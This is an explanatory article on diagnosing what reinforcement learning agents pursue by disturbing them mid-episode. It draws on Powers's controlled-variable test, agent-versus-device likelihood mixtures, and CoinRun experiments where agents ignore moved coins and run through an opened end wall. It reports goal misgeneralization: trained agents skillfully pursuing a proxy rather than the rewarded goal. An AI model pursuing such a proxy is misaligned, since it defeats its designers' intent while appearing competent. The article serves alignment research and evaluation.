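# Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents During an Episode to Find Out What They Restore

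## What a disturbance during an episode can show

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward, a number that its designers attach to the outcomes they want. The agent's policy, usually a neural network, is the rule that turns what it observes into its next action. Training adjusts the policy over many episodes so that the agent collects more reward. An episode is one run of the task, from a starting state to success, failure or a time limit. In the games that researchers often use, each episode takes place on a level, a particular layout of walls, enemies and rewards that may be randomly generated.

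A successful run is weak evidence of what an agent is trying to do. Suppose an agent has learned to solve a single maze with a piece of cheese in the top right corner. It may be steering towards the cheese, or towards the corner whether or not the cheese is there. Or it may be repeating a sequence of actions it memorized in training, regardless of what happens. All three explanations predict the same run, so a hundred more successes in the same maze would not show which one is correct.

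More varied training removes only part of the ambiguity. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) note that agents trained with too little variety tend to memorize simple action sequences. No single sequence of this kind works across many different mazes. But if the cheese is in the same corner of every maze, training still doesn't distinguish an agent that seeks the cheese from one that seeks the corner. The researchers trained their own agents on the platform game CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they placed the coin elsewhere before an episode began, the agents generally ran past it.

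### Powers's test on a thermostat

Psychology had a procedure for telling such explanations apart decades before the CoinRun experiment. William T. Powers developed perceptual control theory, the view that organisms act to keep their perceptions at preferred values. Its central method is the test for the controlled variable. A controlled variable is a quantity that an agent's actions keep at, or return to, a particular value despite disturbances, and a disturbance is a change that the agent did not cause. *Controlled versus controlling; a tutorial* (Powers, 1995) explains the general logic of the test. A household thermostat shows how the test works (the numbers are only for illustration).

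1. Guess a variable. Here it is the temperature of the room, which stands at 20°C while the air outside is at 5°C.
2. Work out what a disturbance would do if nothing opposed it. Suppose the room loses 200 watts for every degree by which it is warmer than the outside. Holding 20°C then takes 3,000 watts. If the outside air drops to −5°C and the heater carries on at 3,000 watts, the room will settle at 10°C. The predicted effect is a fall of 10 degrees.
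3. Apply the disturbance (or wait for the weather to do it) and measure the room.
4. Compare. If the room falls to 10°C, reject the guess and start again with another variable. If it falls by only half a degree, something is working against the cold. Powers asks for an actual effect at least ten times smaller than the predicted one.
5. Check that the opposition comes from the system under study, and that the system senses the variable. The heater's output should have risen to about 4,900 watts. Then cut off the temperature sensor and repeat the experiment. This time the room should go cold.

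The temperature to which the heater keeps returning the room is the reference level, and the test yields it as a by-product.

According to Runkel (2003), in *Do it yourself*, a disturbance that has exactly the predicted effect on a variable rules out control of that variable. A missing effect is only a strong clue that the variable is controlled, because there may be a simpler reason for it. For example, a room with very thick walls would stay warm through a short cold spell even without heating.

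The sensor check in step 5 catches a subtler mistake. Suppose a heater is controlled only by an outdoor thermometer, a version of the feedforward that Powers (1990) discusses in *DEMO1*. Careful tuning could make it hold the room near 20°C when the cold arrives, even though it doesn't sense the room's temperature. Hiding that temperature from it would therefore change nothing, and by Powers's rule the experimenter has guessed the wrong variable. Opening a window would also reveal the mistake. The room would cool, but the outdoor reading would stay the same, so the heater would not respond.

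The ordinary thermostat works in closed loop, meaning that its actions depend on the current situation, which those same actions help to determine. Open-loop actions follow a fixed sequence whatever happens. A little algebra shows why a disturbance all but disappears in one case and not in the other. The model here is a simplified version of the one that the psychologist Richard Marken, in *The Study of Living Control Systems*, uses. Let *p* be the value of the variable, *r* the reference level, *d* the disturbance, and *G* the strength with which the system reacts to an error. The system's action is *G* × (*r* − *p*), and the variable is the sum of action and disturbance, so *p* = *G* × (*r* − *p*) + *d*. Solving for *p* gives

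*p* = (*G* × *r* + *d*) / (1 + *G*).

In a closed-loop system, only 1/(1 + *G*) of the disturbance reaches *p*. With *G* = 9 that is a tenth, which is the margin Powers asks for. An open-loop system contributes some fixed action *a*, so *p* = *a* + *d* and the full disturbance reaches *p*.

Control is harder to spot when one action affects several things at once, as nearly every action of a game-playing agent does. Powers (1979), in *The Nature of Robots*, designed an experiment around this difficulty. A person watches three cursors drift from side to side on a screen and tries to hold one of them still with a single handle that moves all three. A separate, slow disturbance acts on each cursor throughout the run. If *H* is the position of the handle and *D*₁, *D*₂ and *D*₃ are the disturbances, the cursors are at *D*₁ + *H*, *D*₂ − *H* and *D*₃ + *H*. To hold the third cursor at the center,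 the person must keep *H* equal to −*D*₃. The first cursor is then at *D*₁ − *D*₃ and the second at *D*₂ + *D*₃, so both keep moving. In typical runs, the handle's correlation with the disturbance on the chosen cursor was about 0.995 in absolute value, while its correlation with the chosen cursor was only about 0.1. In the 1990 version, a computer identifies the chosen cursor by picking the one whose movements correlate least with the handle's.

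Without the test, observers are much worse at identifying what someone is controlling. *Doing Research on Purpose* (Marken, 2014) reports a small study in which Marken's mouse moved three figures at once while a separate disturbance pushed each one, and he steered one of the three on purpose. Six observers had 20 trials each to say which. Four did no better than chance, which was one in three, and the other two were right about 65% of the time. The test can also miss weak control. A computer that applied it to the same kind of display did best once the person at the mouse had practiced for a few minutes.

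Another of Marken's demonstrations is closer to the problem of the memorized path. Three cars trail a sports car around a screen. One is a control system that controls its distance from the sports car, and the other two just drive the same route. Viewers can't tell which is which by watching. When a viewer uses the mouse to pull the sports car off its route partway through the drive, the control system follows it, and the other two continue along the original route.

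### Restoring, ignoring and breaking down

For the agent in the maze, the guessed variable might be its distance from the cheese, and the disturbance might be a sudden move of the cheese to another corridor. The agent may restore the variable by changing course and approaching the cheese in its new place. It may ignore the change and run competently to the old spot. Or it may break down and get stuck against a wall or wander back and forth.

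Powers's comparison alone does not distinguish ignoring from breaking down, since the distance to the cheese stays wrong in both cases. AI safety researchers particularly want to tell them apart. In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. Often this is a proxy, a feature that occurred together with reward in training, as the corner did with the cheese.

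Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, show the difference between losing skill and skillfully pursuing the wrong goal, using a single agent in a three-dimensional world. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, did nothing coherent, and scored about the same as an agent that does nothing. When they gave it a misleading partner to follow, it moved around as skillfully as ever but collected one penalty after another and scored far worse. They made both changes to the test set-up, not in the middle of a run. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds a practical reason to distinguish the two failures. A better model of its world should make a planning agent break down less often, but if the agent's plans aim at the wrong goal, the better model helps it reach that goal.

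If an agent ignores the moved cheese, its behavior rules out one explanation but leaves at least two. Moving the agent itself can then distinguish between them.

| What the agent is doing | The cheese moves | The agent moves to another corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Steering towards the cheese | Goes to the new place | Finds a new route to the cheese |
| Steering towards the corner | Goes to the corner | Finds a new route to the corner |
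| Replaying a memorized path | Makes the same moves as before | Makes the same moves from the wrong place and ends up somewhere else |

Both tests are needed. Moving only the cheese doesn't show whether the agent is heading for the corner or following a memorized path, and moving only the agent doesn't show whether it is heading for the cheese or the corner. Even an agent that passes both tests might be using a very large stored table of responses.

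Removing the object altogether is a worse test, because the result can fit both a control system and a fixed movement. Marken discusses a greylag goose that rolls an egg back to her nest with her bill. If someone removes the egg just after she starts, she completes the movement anyway. The ethologists Konrad Lorenz and Nikolaas Tinbergen took this for a fixed pattern that runs to its end once started, which would make it open loop. Marken points out that a control system might do the same. If the goose is acting to keep the pressure of the egg against her bill, she will keep pulling to get it back when it vanishes. People in a computer tracking task likewise keep moving the mouse for a while after the program secretly disconnects it from the cursor. An experimenter who wants to see a variable restored has to leave the subject some means of restoring it, which for a maze agent means an open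 route to the cheese.

Breaking down is the hardest outcome to interpret, because the agent may have been pursuing the cheese all along but lack the skill to reach it from its new position. Shah and colleagues ask whether the agent is capable of the intended task in the new setting. They count it as capable if it could learn to do the task well with only a little further tuning, compared with learning it from scratch. If it is not capable, its failure does not count as goal misgeneralization. Marken similarly warns that a person's single failure to oppose a disturbance does not rule out that they are controlling the disturbed variable, because they may want a different value of it at that moment or may be giving way to pursue another aim.

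### Changes before an episode and changes during one

In many well-known experiments on reinforcement learning agents, researchers changed the level before the episode began. For example, they put the cheese in an unusual place in a maze and then ran the agent from the start. A change during the episode happens after the agent has begun moving. Whether this timing affects the result depends on whether the policy has memory.

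A memoryless policy chooses its action from the current observation only. If the cheese moves at the twentieth step, when the agent is halfway through the maze, the policy gives each action the same probability as it would in a new episode that started with the agent and the cheese in those positions. The maze also responds to each action in the same way, so the two runs can differ only by chance, except that the interrupted run has less time left before its limit. Langosco and colleagues used feedforward networks, which carry no internal state from one step to the next, so interrupting their agents could show nothing that a well-chosen starting state would not.

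This holds only for runs that begin from the same state, and in practice they seldom do. A researcher who moves the cheese but always starts the agent at the usual entrance will see only the states between that entrance and wherever the agent goes. Moving the agent partway through, or starting it in odd places, adds off-path states, which the agent could be in but does not reach by following its own policy. These matter especially for the memorized path, because a memoryless policy cannot count its steps. It can replay a winding route only by reacting to the view that each move produces, and an off-path state interrupts that sequence. The last entry in the table above is therefore what a true open-loop replay would produce, whereas a memoryless agent with a memorized route might get stuck.

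A recurrent policy carries an internal state from step to step, so what it saw earlier can affect its actions. Suppose an agent in a maze with one fork sees the whole maze at every step, and the cheese starts down the left branch. After five steps, before the agent reaches the fork, the experimenter moves the cheese to the right branch. A memoryless policy that steers towards the cheese turns right, as it would if the cheese had been there from the start. A recurrent policy may turn left because its internal state still holds the cheese's old position, even if it always turns right in episodes that begin with the cheese on the right.

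Together, the two runs support the claim that the agent heads for the place where it first observed the cheese. The interrupted run alone might suggest that the cheese's location doesn't affect where the agent goes. The run with the changed level alone would suggest that it does, but would not reveal that the agent can act on outdated information. It also helps to let the interrupted run continue past the fork. If the agent reaches the empty end of the left branch, then turns round and goes to the cheese, it has restored the variable late. If it stays at the empty spot, it was probably aiming for that place rather than for the cheese.

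## A gridworld with a moved goal and a moved start

Take an empty grid of 9 by 9 cells with a wall around it, and write each cell as (column, row), counting rows from the bottom. During training the agent always started at (1,5), on the left edge, and an object worth a reward always stood at (9,5), on the right edge. The agent learned to take eight steps to the right. At least four policies fit this path:

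- seek the object, wherever it is
- seek the place (9,5), whatever is there
- move right until the wall
- replay the eight actions and then stop

After the fourth step, when the agent is at (5,5), the experimenter can make one of three changes. The table lists the cell where the agent ends up under each policy.

| Change after step 4 | Seek the object | Seek the place | Move right until the wall | Replay the eight actions |
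|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the agent up two, to (5,7) | (9,5) | (9,5) | (9,7) | (9,7) |
| Move the agent back three, to (2,5) | (9,5) | (9,5) | (9,5) | (6,5) |
| Move the object to (7,2) | (7,2) | (9,5) | (9,5) | (9,5) |

Each row disturbs something different, as in Powers's test for the controlled variable. Together the three rows separate all four policies, and all three are necessary. Without the first, the place-seeker looks like the policy that moves right until it reaches the wall. Without the second, that policy looks like the replay. Without the third, the object-seeker looks like the place-seeker.

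The experimenter could also make all three changes at once, which would put the agent at (2,7) and the object at (7,2). The four policies would then end at (7,2), (9,5), (9,7) and (6,7), so one run would be enough to tell them apart. But if a real agent got stuck, the experimenter wouldn't know which change had caused this.

Replaying memorized actions is a realistic alternative explanation for an agent's behavior. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) examines a popular test-bed of Atari games in which the agent always starts from the same state and, in almost every game, a given sequence of actions always has the same outcome. An agent can therefore do well by memorizing a sequence, and you can't tell from its score that it has done so. To prevent this, the paper recommends "sticky actions", where the emulator sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying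 out the new one. This small disturbance during the episode would be useless on the 9 by 9 grid, where the agent takes the same action eight times and repeating it changes nothing.

A memoryless policy can't count steps, so it could memorize only a move for each cell on the route. If the experimenter put such an agent back at (2,5), it would walk right to (9,5), as a place-seeker would. At (5,7), which is off the route, it would have no memorized move and might do anything.

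### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues included this kind of route-follower in a gridworld experiment to distinguish it from an agent that skillfully pursues the wrong goal. They compared probabilities instead of end cells, using a method that Orseau, McGill and Legg had introduced in *Agents and Devices* (2018). Orseau also ran the experiment.

The idea goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described two ways to predict what a system will do. We can work from its physical mechanism, as with a falling stone, or treat it as if it had beliefs and desires and acted rationally. Orseau and colleagues turned these into two kinds of model. A device is a rule that maps inputs directly to actions, while an agent is a goal plus the assumption that the system pursues it reasonably well. The method compares how probable each kind of model makes the observed behavior.

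Let τ be a trajectory, the record of where the system went and what it did. Langosco and colleagues define two mixtures, which are weighted averages over many models:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) × η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) × η_dev(d)

In the agent mixture, R runs over reward functions, each of which is a possible goal, and p_agt(τ | R) is the probability that something pursuing R would produce τ. In the device mixture, d runs over fixed policies, and p_dev(τ | d) is the probability that d would produce τ. The weights η are priors, meaning how plausible each goal or device is before anyone has seen the trajectory. If agents and devices are equally likely at the outset, Bayes' rule gives

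P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)).

A policy therefore undergoes goal misgeneralization if, in a test environment that differs from training, its reward is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average for its trajectories. The low reward excludes policies that still do what their designers wanted, and the inequality excludes policies that have stopped doing anything sensible. The same quantities also indicate which goal the policy appears to pursue, because the probability of a goal R given τ is proportional to p_agt(τ | R) × η_agt(R).

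To compute the mixtures, Langosco and colleagues had to specify the reward functions, the agents and the devices. Each reward function gives a reward of 1 for one particular cell and 0 elsewhere, and every accessible cell is equally likely to be the goal. An agent makes a best move towards its goal with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. The calculation averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1, so an agent that often makes mistakes still counts as an agent. A device's only input is the kind of cell (empty, wall, start or goal) that lies ahead in the direction of its last move. It looks up its next move in a table, but makes some other move with probability ε.

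### Four kinds of trajectory

The grid was 20 by 20 cells, and the agent could move up, down, left or right. The researchers generated the trajectories with simple rules instead of a trained network. The rules imitate how a policy might behave after training with a fixed start and a fixed goal. The researchers made all their changes before each episode began, drawing a new random start for every trajectory and a new random goal for two of the four trajectory types.

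The table gives the rule for each type and the results. The middle columns are negative logarithms, so a smaller number means the mixture fits the trajectories better.

| Type | Goal | Rule for the trajectory | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | Usual cell | Shortest path to the usual cell | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | Random cell | Shortest path to the usual cell, ignoring the actual goal | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
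| Capability failure | Usual cell | Random moves for 50 steps, but if it crosses the memorized route, it follows that route to the goal | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | Random cell | Shortest path to the actual goal | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

Three of the types count as agents by a wide margin, and only the policy with a memorized path counts as a device. For the in-distribution trajectories, the logarithms differ by about 15, so the agent mixture makes these trajectories more than three million times as probable as the device mixture does. The robust type and the misgeneralizing type get the same probability of being an agent. The reward distinguishes them, because only the misgeneralizing type misses the actual goal.

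The margin for the memorized path is much narrower. A probability of 0.0674 means that the device mixture makes those trajectories only about 14 times as probable as the agent mixture does. Its score of 69 is also about what random guessing among four moves would get over 50 steps (50 × ln 4 ≈ 69.3). Neither mixture predicts the wandering well, and the agent mixture does slightly worse. Orseau and colleagues had found the same with a 100-step random walk, which their method classified as a device with probability 0.92.

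So the method detects the loss of skill away from the route but not the memorizing. Once on its route, the policy follows a shortest path to the goal, and the agent mixture explains that behavior well. The devices in this experiment couldn't store a winding route anyway, because they receive only the contents of the cell in front of them, not their position.

### The same score on the 9 by 9 grid

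Applying the formulas of Orseau and colleagues to the opening example, with all 81 cells as possible goals, shows what affects the score. If an agent makes *T* moves, all of them best for its goal, averaging over ε gives a probability of 1/(*T* + 1), which is then divided by the number of equally good moves at each step. For the goal (9,5) and the undisturbed eight-step path, this gives 1/9, or 1/729 after multiplying by the prior of 1/81. Other goals raise the total to about 1/710.

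The device mixture treats each situation separately, where a situation is the kind of cell ahead and the last move. A situation that comes up *n* times and is always followed by the same move contributes 6/((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)(*n* + 3)). Assuming the agent starts facing right, it sees an empty cell ahead seven times, which contributes 1/120, and the object ahead once, which contributes 1/4. The product is 1/480, so the probability of being an agent is about 0.40. The undisturbed run therefore doesn't settle whether the system is an agent.

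The next table adds three runs that include a disturbance after step 4. It assumes that reaching a goal would have ended the episode.

| Run | Agent mixture | Device mixture | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance, eight steps right | 1/710 | 1/480 | 0.40 |
| Agent put at (5,7), goes down twice, then right to (9,5) | 1/3,500 | 1/67,200 | 0.95 |
| Agent put at (5,7), goes right to the wall, then down to (9,5) | 1/11,400 | 1/2,640 | 0.19 |
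| Agent put at (2,5), replays four moves and stops at (6,5) | 1/177 | 1/165 | 0.48 |

In the second run, one disturbance turns an ambiguous path into fairly strong evidence of a goal. To produce this path, a device would have to turn down at one empty cell but continue right at others that look the same, which is improbable under the device mixture. This is presumably also why the devices did so badly on the longer paths of the 20 by 20 grid.

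The third run ends at the same cell but gets a much lower score. A simple reflex, "go right, and turn down at the wall", would produce the same run. The opening table left out this fifth policy, which would look like a place-seeker there when the agent is moved up two. Moving the agent down two would distinguish the two policies, because the reflex would turn down at the wall, away from (9,5).

The fourth run is a plain replay, as its end cell shows, since the agent stopped in the middle of an empty row. Its score is still close to one half, because eight moves to the right are the best moves for any goal from (6,5) to (9,5), and the formulas don't cover standing still.

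Moving the object during an episode raises a further difficulty, because an agent that follows the object seems to switch goals if every goal is a fixed cell. Orseau and colleagues tested a trajectory that headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. With a single goal for the whole run, the agent mixture explained it worse than the device mixture did (a negative logarithm of 92 against 64). When they allowed occasional switches of goal, the figure for the agent mixture fell to 30. Langosco and colleagues did not allow switching. They counted the actual goal cell as a possible target, but it stayed in one place throughout each trajectory. To score an object-seeker correctly in the third row of the opening table, the set of reward functions would need to include one whose target moves with the object.

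### The choice of priors and the cost

The answer also depends on which goals and devices the observer puts into the mixtures. In the gridworld every goal is a cell, so an agent that always moves right looks as if it were seeking whichever cell it reaches at the wall. In a video game, the possible goals include objects, directions, places and combinations of them, and Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over objectives is hard to define. They add that systems of several agents don't fit naturally into the division between agents and devices.

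The choice of devices matters as much. Even the simple devices that Orseau and colleagues use, which distinguish 24 situations, have 4²⁴ (about 10¹⁴) deterministic versions. If the devices can be arbitrary computer programs, one of them can contain a general-purpose planner, and describing an agent as a device then adds only a fixed amount to the description's length. Penalizing programs for running time avoids this, but it can favor agents so much that everything looks like one. To compensate, Orseau and colleagues suggest a heavier penalty on goals.

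They accept that the result is subjective. They cite Dennett's thermostat as a borderline case, since "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions. Powers's test gives a clearer answer for a thermostat because it depends on what happens to the temperature, not on which description is shorter. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further, arguing that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively from either a system's behavior or its internal states.

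In a small gridworld, finding the best moves for every possible goal is easy. But for a game like CoinRun, computing p_agt(τ | R) faithfully would mean training a new agent for every reward function R and recording what it does, which Langosco and colleagues call intractable. Each of their training runs took roughly 30 hours on a graphics processor, so one mixture over only 400 candidate goals, the number of cells in their gridworld, would take about 12,000 hours. They didn't compute the mixtures for any of their trained agents.

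### What later work did with the method

Later papers on goal misgeneralization use the same idea without the calculation. *CoinRun* (2023) defines goal misgeneralization through two reward functions. The agent behaves as a maximizer of the wrong one in both training and test environments, but this coincides with maximizing the right one only in training. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) uses an informal definition in which the policy acts capably but appears to optimize another goal. Without a device mixture, neither definition includes a numerical test of whether the agent is still acting capably.

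Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, made the most direct attempt to reduce the computation required. They define a policy's goal-directedness as the probability of drawing it by picking a random reward function and taking a near-optimal policy for it, divided by the probability of drawing it by picking a policy at random. They train a classifier to predict which of the two procedures produced a given policy, which avoids summing over all reward functions. If the classifier assigns probability *P* to the reward-function procedure, the ratio is *P*/(1 − *P*).

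The classifier could separate the two kinds of policy in toy problems with ten states. Xu and Rivera also tried similar classifiers on Taxi, a small game in which the agent delivers a passenger. They changed 70 to 80 of the actions in trained policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifiers rated these broken policies about as goal-directed as the intact ones. That is a serious failure for anyone who wants to tell a wrong goal from lost skill, and Xu and Rivera call their Taxi tests inconclusive.

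Another successor, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), replaces the devices with a simpler baseline. It measures how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it acts at random. In its example, a mouse stands between two cells, one of which holds cheese, and goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The best goal-based prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin flip. The mouse scores the difference, 0.19, while a mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69.

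This measure avoids the choice of devices, but on its own it can't distinguish the four policies at the start of this section. If the time limit is eight steps, the only way from (1,5) to (9,5) is to move right every time. All four policies do this in undisturbed runs, so they all get the maximum score of 8 × ln 4 ≈ 11.1 for the goal (9,5). MacDermott and colleagues recognize the general problem, which is that their score describes behavior in situations the system normally encounters, where a spurious goal can predict behavior as well as the true one. They suggest that interventions might distinguish the two, but leave this to future work.

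In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) had already defined an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. An intervention to test this in the 9 by 9 grid would change what the controls do, for example by making "right" move the agent left, to see whether the policy adapts.

More recent gridworld experiments use language models, which are given the goal in the prompt. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells. Before an episode began, they swapped the start and the goal, or reflected, rotated or transposed the whole grid. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on its performance, which is evidence against the model preferring a particular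 direction or corner.

A useless key did affect the model's behaviour. The researchers had tested the model on grids where it needed a key to open a door. When they removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. On grids with two equally short routes, it picked up a key lying on one of them 67.3% of the time. The researchers made all these changes before the first step, as with the trajectories of Langosco and colleagues.

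Arghal and colleagues also trained a small network to reconstruct, from the model's internal activations, where the model represented the walls, the goal and itself. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9% would have been right on the reconstructed one. An agent that misses a moved goal might therefore still be seeking the goal, but in the wrong place. Neither the cell where it ends up nor a comparison of agents and devices would reveal this.

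Changes during an episode are rarer. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) reports one with agents that receive a description of their goal at every step and carry an internal state. In 500 tasks, the researchers lengthened the episode and changed the goal a third of the way through, which had never happened in training. For comparison, they also reset the agent's internal state when the goal changed, as if a new episode were starting. Performance was almost identical with and without the reset, so the memory of the old goal didn't hold the agents back. The experiment doesn't test for proxies, though, because the researchers changed the instructions and not the position of an object.

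*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a task closer to a physical disturbance. A language model has to build a tower of 15 blocks, which collapses once it reaches a certain height. The model can then give up or start again, and the paper treats the latter as a sign of goal-directedness. Replay remains a possible explanation here too. In a related test, the paper counts how often a model repeats a measurement, but it warns that language models can get stuck producing the same output, so the count doesn't distinguish habit from deliberate choice. A partial collapse would be a better test. If only the top three blocks fell, a model tracking the tower's height would add three, while one repeating a building routine would start on another fifteen.

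## CoinRun with a moved coin and a wall the agent can walk through

The four policies on the 9 by 9 grid are hypothetical, but the same ambiguity has appeared in trained neural networks. The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a platform game that agents play from screen pixels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents play levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are deadly chasms, saws and enemies that pace back and forth. The coin is the only source of reward. An episode ends when the character takes the coin or dies, or after 1,000 steps.

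### Running past the coin

*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) was the first paper to describe agents running past a moved coin. The same team later expanded it into *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, then tested it on new levels, placing the coin at a random, reachable spot before each episode began. The agent avoided obstacles as well as before on its way to the end of the level.

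You could not tell from the agent's score alone that it was ignoring the coin, because the coin often lies on its way. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the test on 50,000 levels in their 2023 paper, *CoinRun*, and their agent took the coin in 59.13% of them. A blind baseline, which never looked at the screen and switched at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and to the right, took it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small lead could come entirely from dying and getting stuck less often. In one level, the coin was in view behind the trained agent while it kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

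Shah and colleagues used a more direct baseline. They trained their own agents with the coin at the end of the level, then tested them with the coin in other places, once visible and once invisible. The levels were otherwise the same, so the agents could only collect an invisible coin by bumping into it by accident. They earned nearly the same reward in both cases, which is strong evidence that they were not controlling their distance from the coin.

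These agents were recurrent, so they could in principle have remembered passing a coin and gone back for it. In the example videos that Shah and colleagues selected to show the failure, the agent goes to the end of the level and gets no reward before time runs out. Here too, the researchers placed the coin before the episode and did not move it afterwards.

### A few random coins in training

The failure depends on how reliably the coin's position predicts the end of the level. Koch and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed randomly in 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10% of levels, then tested each agent with the coin always placed randomly. They separately counted failures where the agent reached the end without the coin and failures where it died or got stuck. Agents reached the end without the coin less often as the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin rose.

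The team also described the results in a blog post, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021; jbkjr is Koch's username). A reader pointed out in the comments that random coins in only 2% of levels had cut the first kind of failure to about a third, but that the second kind had become more frequent. The reader guessed that a few random coins teach the agent that going right is not enough, without teaching it to do anything harder.

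Shah and colleagues instead placed the coin uniformly at random within the last 20% of the level, in steps of 10%, so about two thirds of their training levels had a coin short of the end. The resulting agent collected coins anywhere in the level, including the first four fifths, where it had never seen one in training, so a memorized set of coin positions cannot explain its behavior.

### Opening the end wall

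Once the coin is ruled out as the goal, an agent that seeks the end wall still looks the same as one that presses right whenever it can, because a solid wall stops both. The agent's distance from the wall stays at zero either way, so Runkel's warning about missing effects applies.

Koch and colleagues separated the two explanations by letting the character walk through the end wall. They made this change before the episode, but it had no effect until the agent reached the wall. An agent that was controlling its distance from the wall should have stopped there, or turned back after overshooting. The CoinRun agent kept moving right and passed through the wall all 114 times it got there, and the researchers report no case of it returning. If each arrival counts as an independent trial, we can be 95% confident that the agent would stop at the wall in fewer than 2.6% of cases. The agent was therefore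 not acting to reach the wall and stay there.

Two features of the setup limit what else the result shows. The policy had no memory and received one frame at a time, so the agent could have turned back to the wall only while the wall was on the screen. In training, the episode ended when the agent took the coin, which lay just in front of the wall, so the agent never learned what to do on the other side. Repeating the test with a recurrent agent would show whether an agent that can remember the wall returns to it.

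### What the critic valued

Koch and colleagues trained their agent with an actor-critic method, which uses two parts of a neural network. The actor chooses actions. The critic estimates how much reward to expect from the current situation, and training uses this estimate to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. The critic has no direct role in choosing actions, so the actor's choices can lead toward something other than what the critic rates highly.

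To find out what raised the critic's value estimates, the researchers averaged them over 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The researchers also calculated which pixels most affected the estimates. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, although this method could not rule out that the coin had some effect.

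The permeable wall exposed the disagreement between the actor and the critic. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked at around step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall, but the actor kept the agent moving forward. An agent that followed the critic's estimates would have stayed at the wall or returned to it. Koch and colleagues call what the actor learned a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

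The critic's estimates were reasonable during training, when being near the wall meant that a coin was within reach. Most of the rise in its estimates towards the end probably reflects the hazards that the agent had already survived. The delay before the reward explains little of the rise, because the researchers used a discount factor of 0.999 per step, which makes a coin 100 steps away worth about 90% of one within reach. The actor could learn something simpler, to move right, because that was nearly always a good choice. The researchers suggest that training favored this behavior because it was simpler.

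The disagreement matters to anyone trying to infer an agent's goal from its critic. Here, the critic's estimates would have suggested that the agent was trying to reach the wall, but the experiment with the permeable wall showed that it wasn't.

Examining internal features can mislead in a similar way. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Jacob Hilton and colleagues found a feature in another CoinRun agent that appeared to detect coins, and signs that the critic assigned them positive value. When jbkjr and Langosco ran that agent on levels with moved coins, it also ignored the coins. The critic generally no longer assigned them positive value, and several features now responded to images that contained coins, often together with saws or colored ground.

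Hilton noted in the comments that his team had trained the agent on the original version of CoinRun, while the levels with moved coins came from a later version. According to the software's official page, *Procedurally Generated Game-Like RL Environments*, the original game drew velocity information onto the image and the later one does not. Either the moved coins or the change of version could therefore have affected the agent's features.

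### Is "move right" a controlled variable?

Koch and colleagues conclude that the policy pursues a "move right" objective. In Powers's terms this is not yet a controlled variable, because it names no value for the agent's actions to restore. There are at least three possibilities, none of them a memorized path, since the agent copes with levels it has never seen:

- The agent controls its speed to the right.
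- The agent seeks some place at the far right of the level.
- Moving right is just the agent's default action, which it interrupts to jump or to avoid a hazard.

The sensor check in Powers's test makes the first possibility unlikely for this agent. The agent sees only one frame at a time, and this version of the game does not display velocity. The agent therefore cannot sense the velocity it would have to control, unless the drawing of the character indicates its speed.

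That leaves the place and the default action. Carrying the agent back partway through a run would not distinguish between them, as the table shows.

| Change during the episode | Seeks a place at the end of the level | Moves right by default |
|---|---|---|
| Carry the agent back ten cells | Runs right again | Runs right again |
| Carry it through the open wall | Turns back | Keeps running right |
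| Block its way with a barrier that it can get round only by first going left | Goes left, then round | Keeps pressing against the barrier |

The permeable wall experiment resembled the case in the second row, except that the agent walked through the wall by itself. The result favors the default action explanation, although the agent might have been heading for a place further to the right. The barrier would test that possibility too, since an agent heading for such a place would have to go around it.

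Getting stuck at the barrier would be inconclusive, however, because the agent may never have learned to take a detour. An agent trained with randomly placed coins would be a useful control. If it can go around the barrier to reach a coin, the detour is at least learnable in this game. The experimenter could then give the original agent a little extra training on detours and repeat the test.

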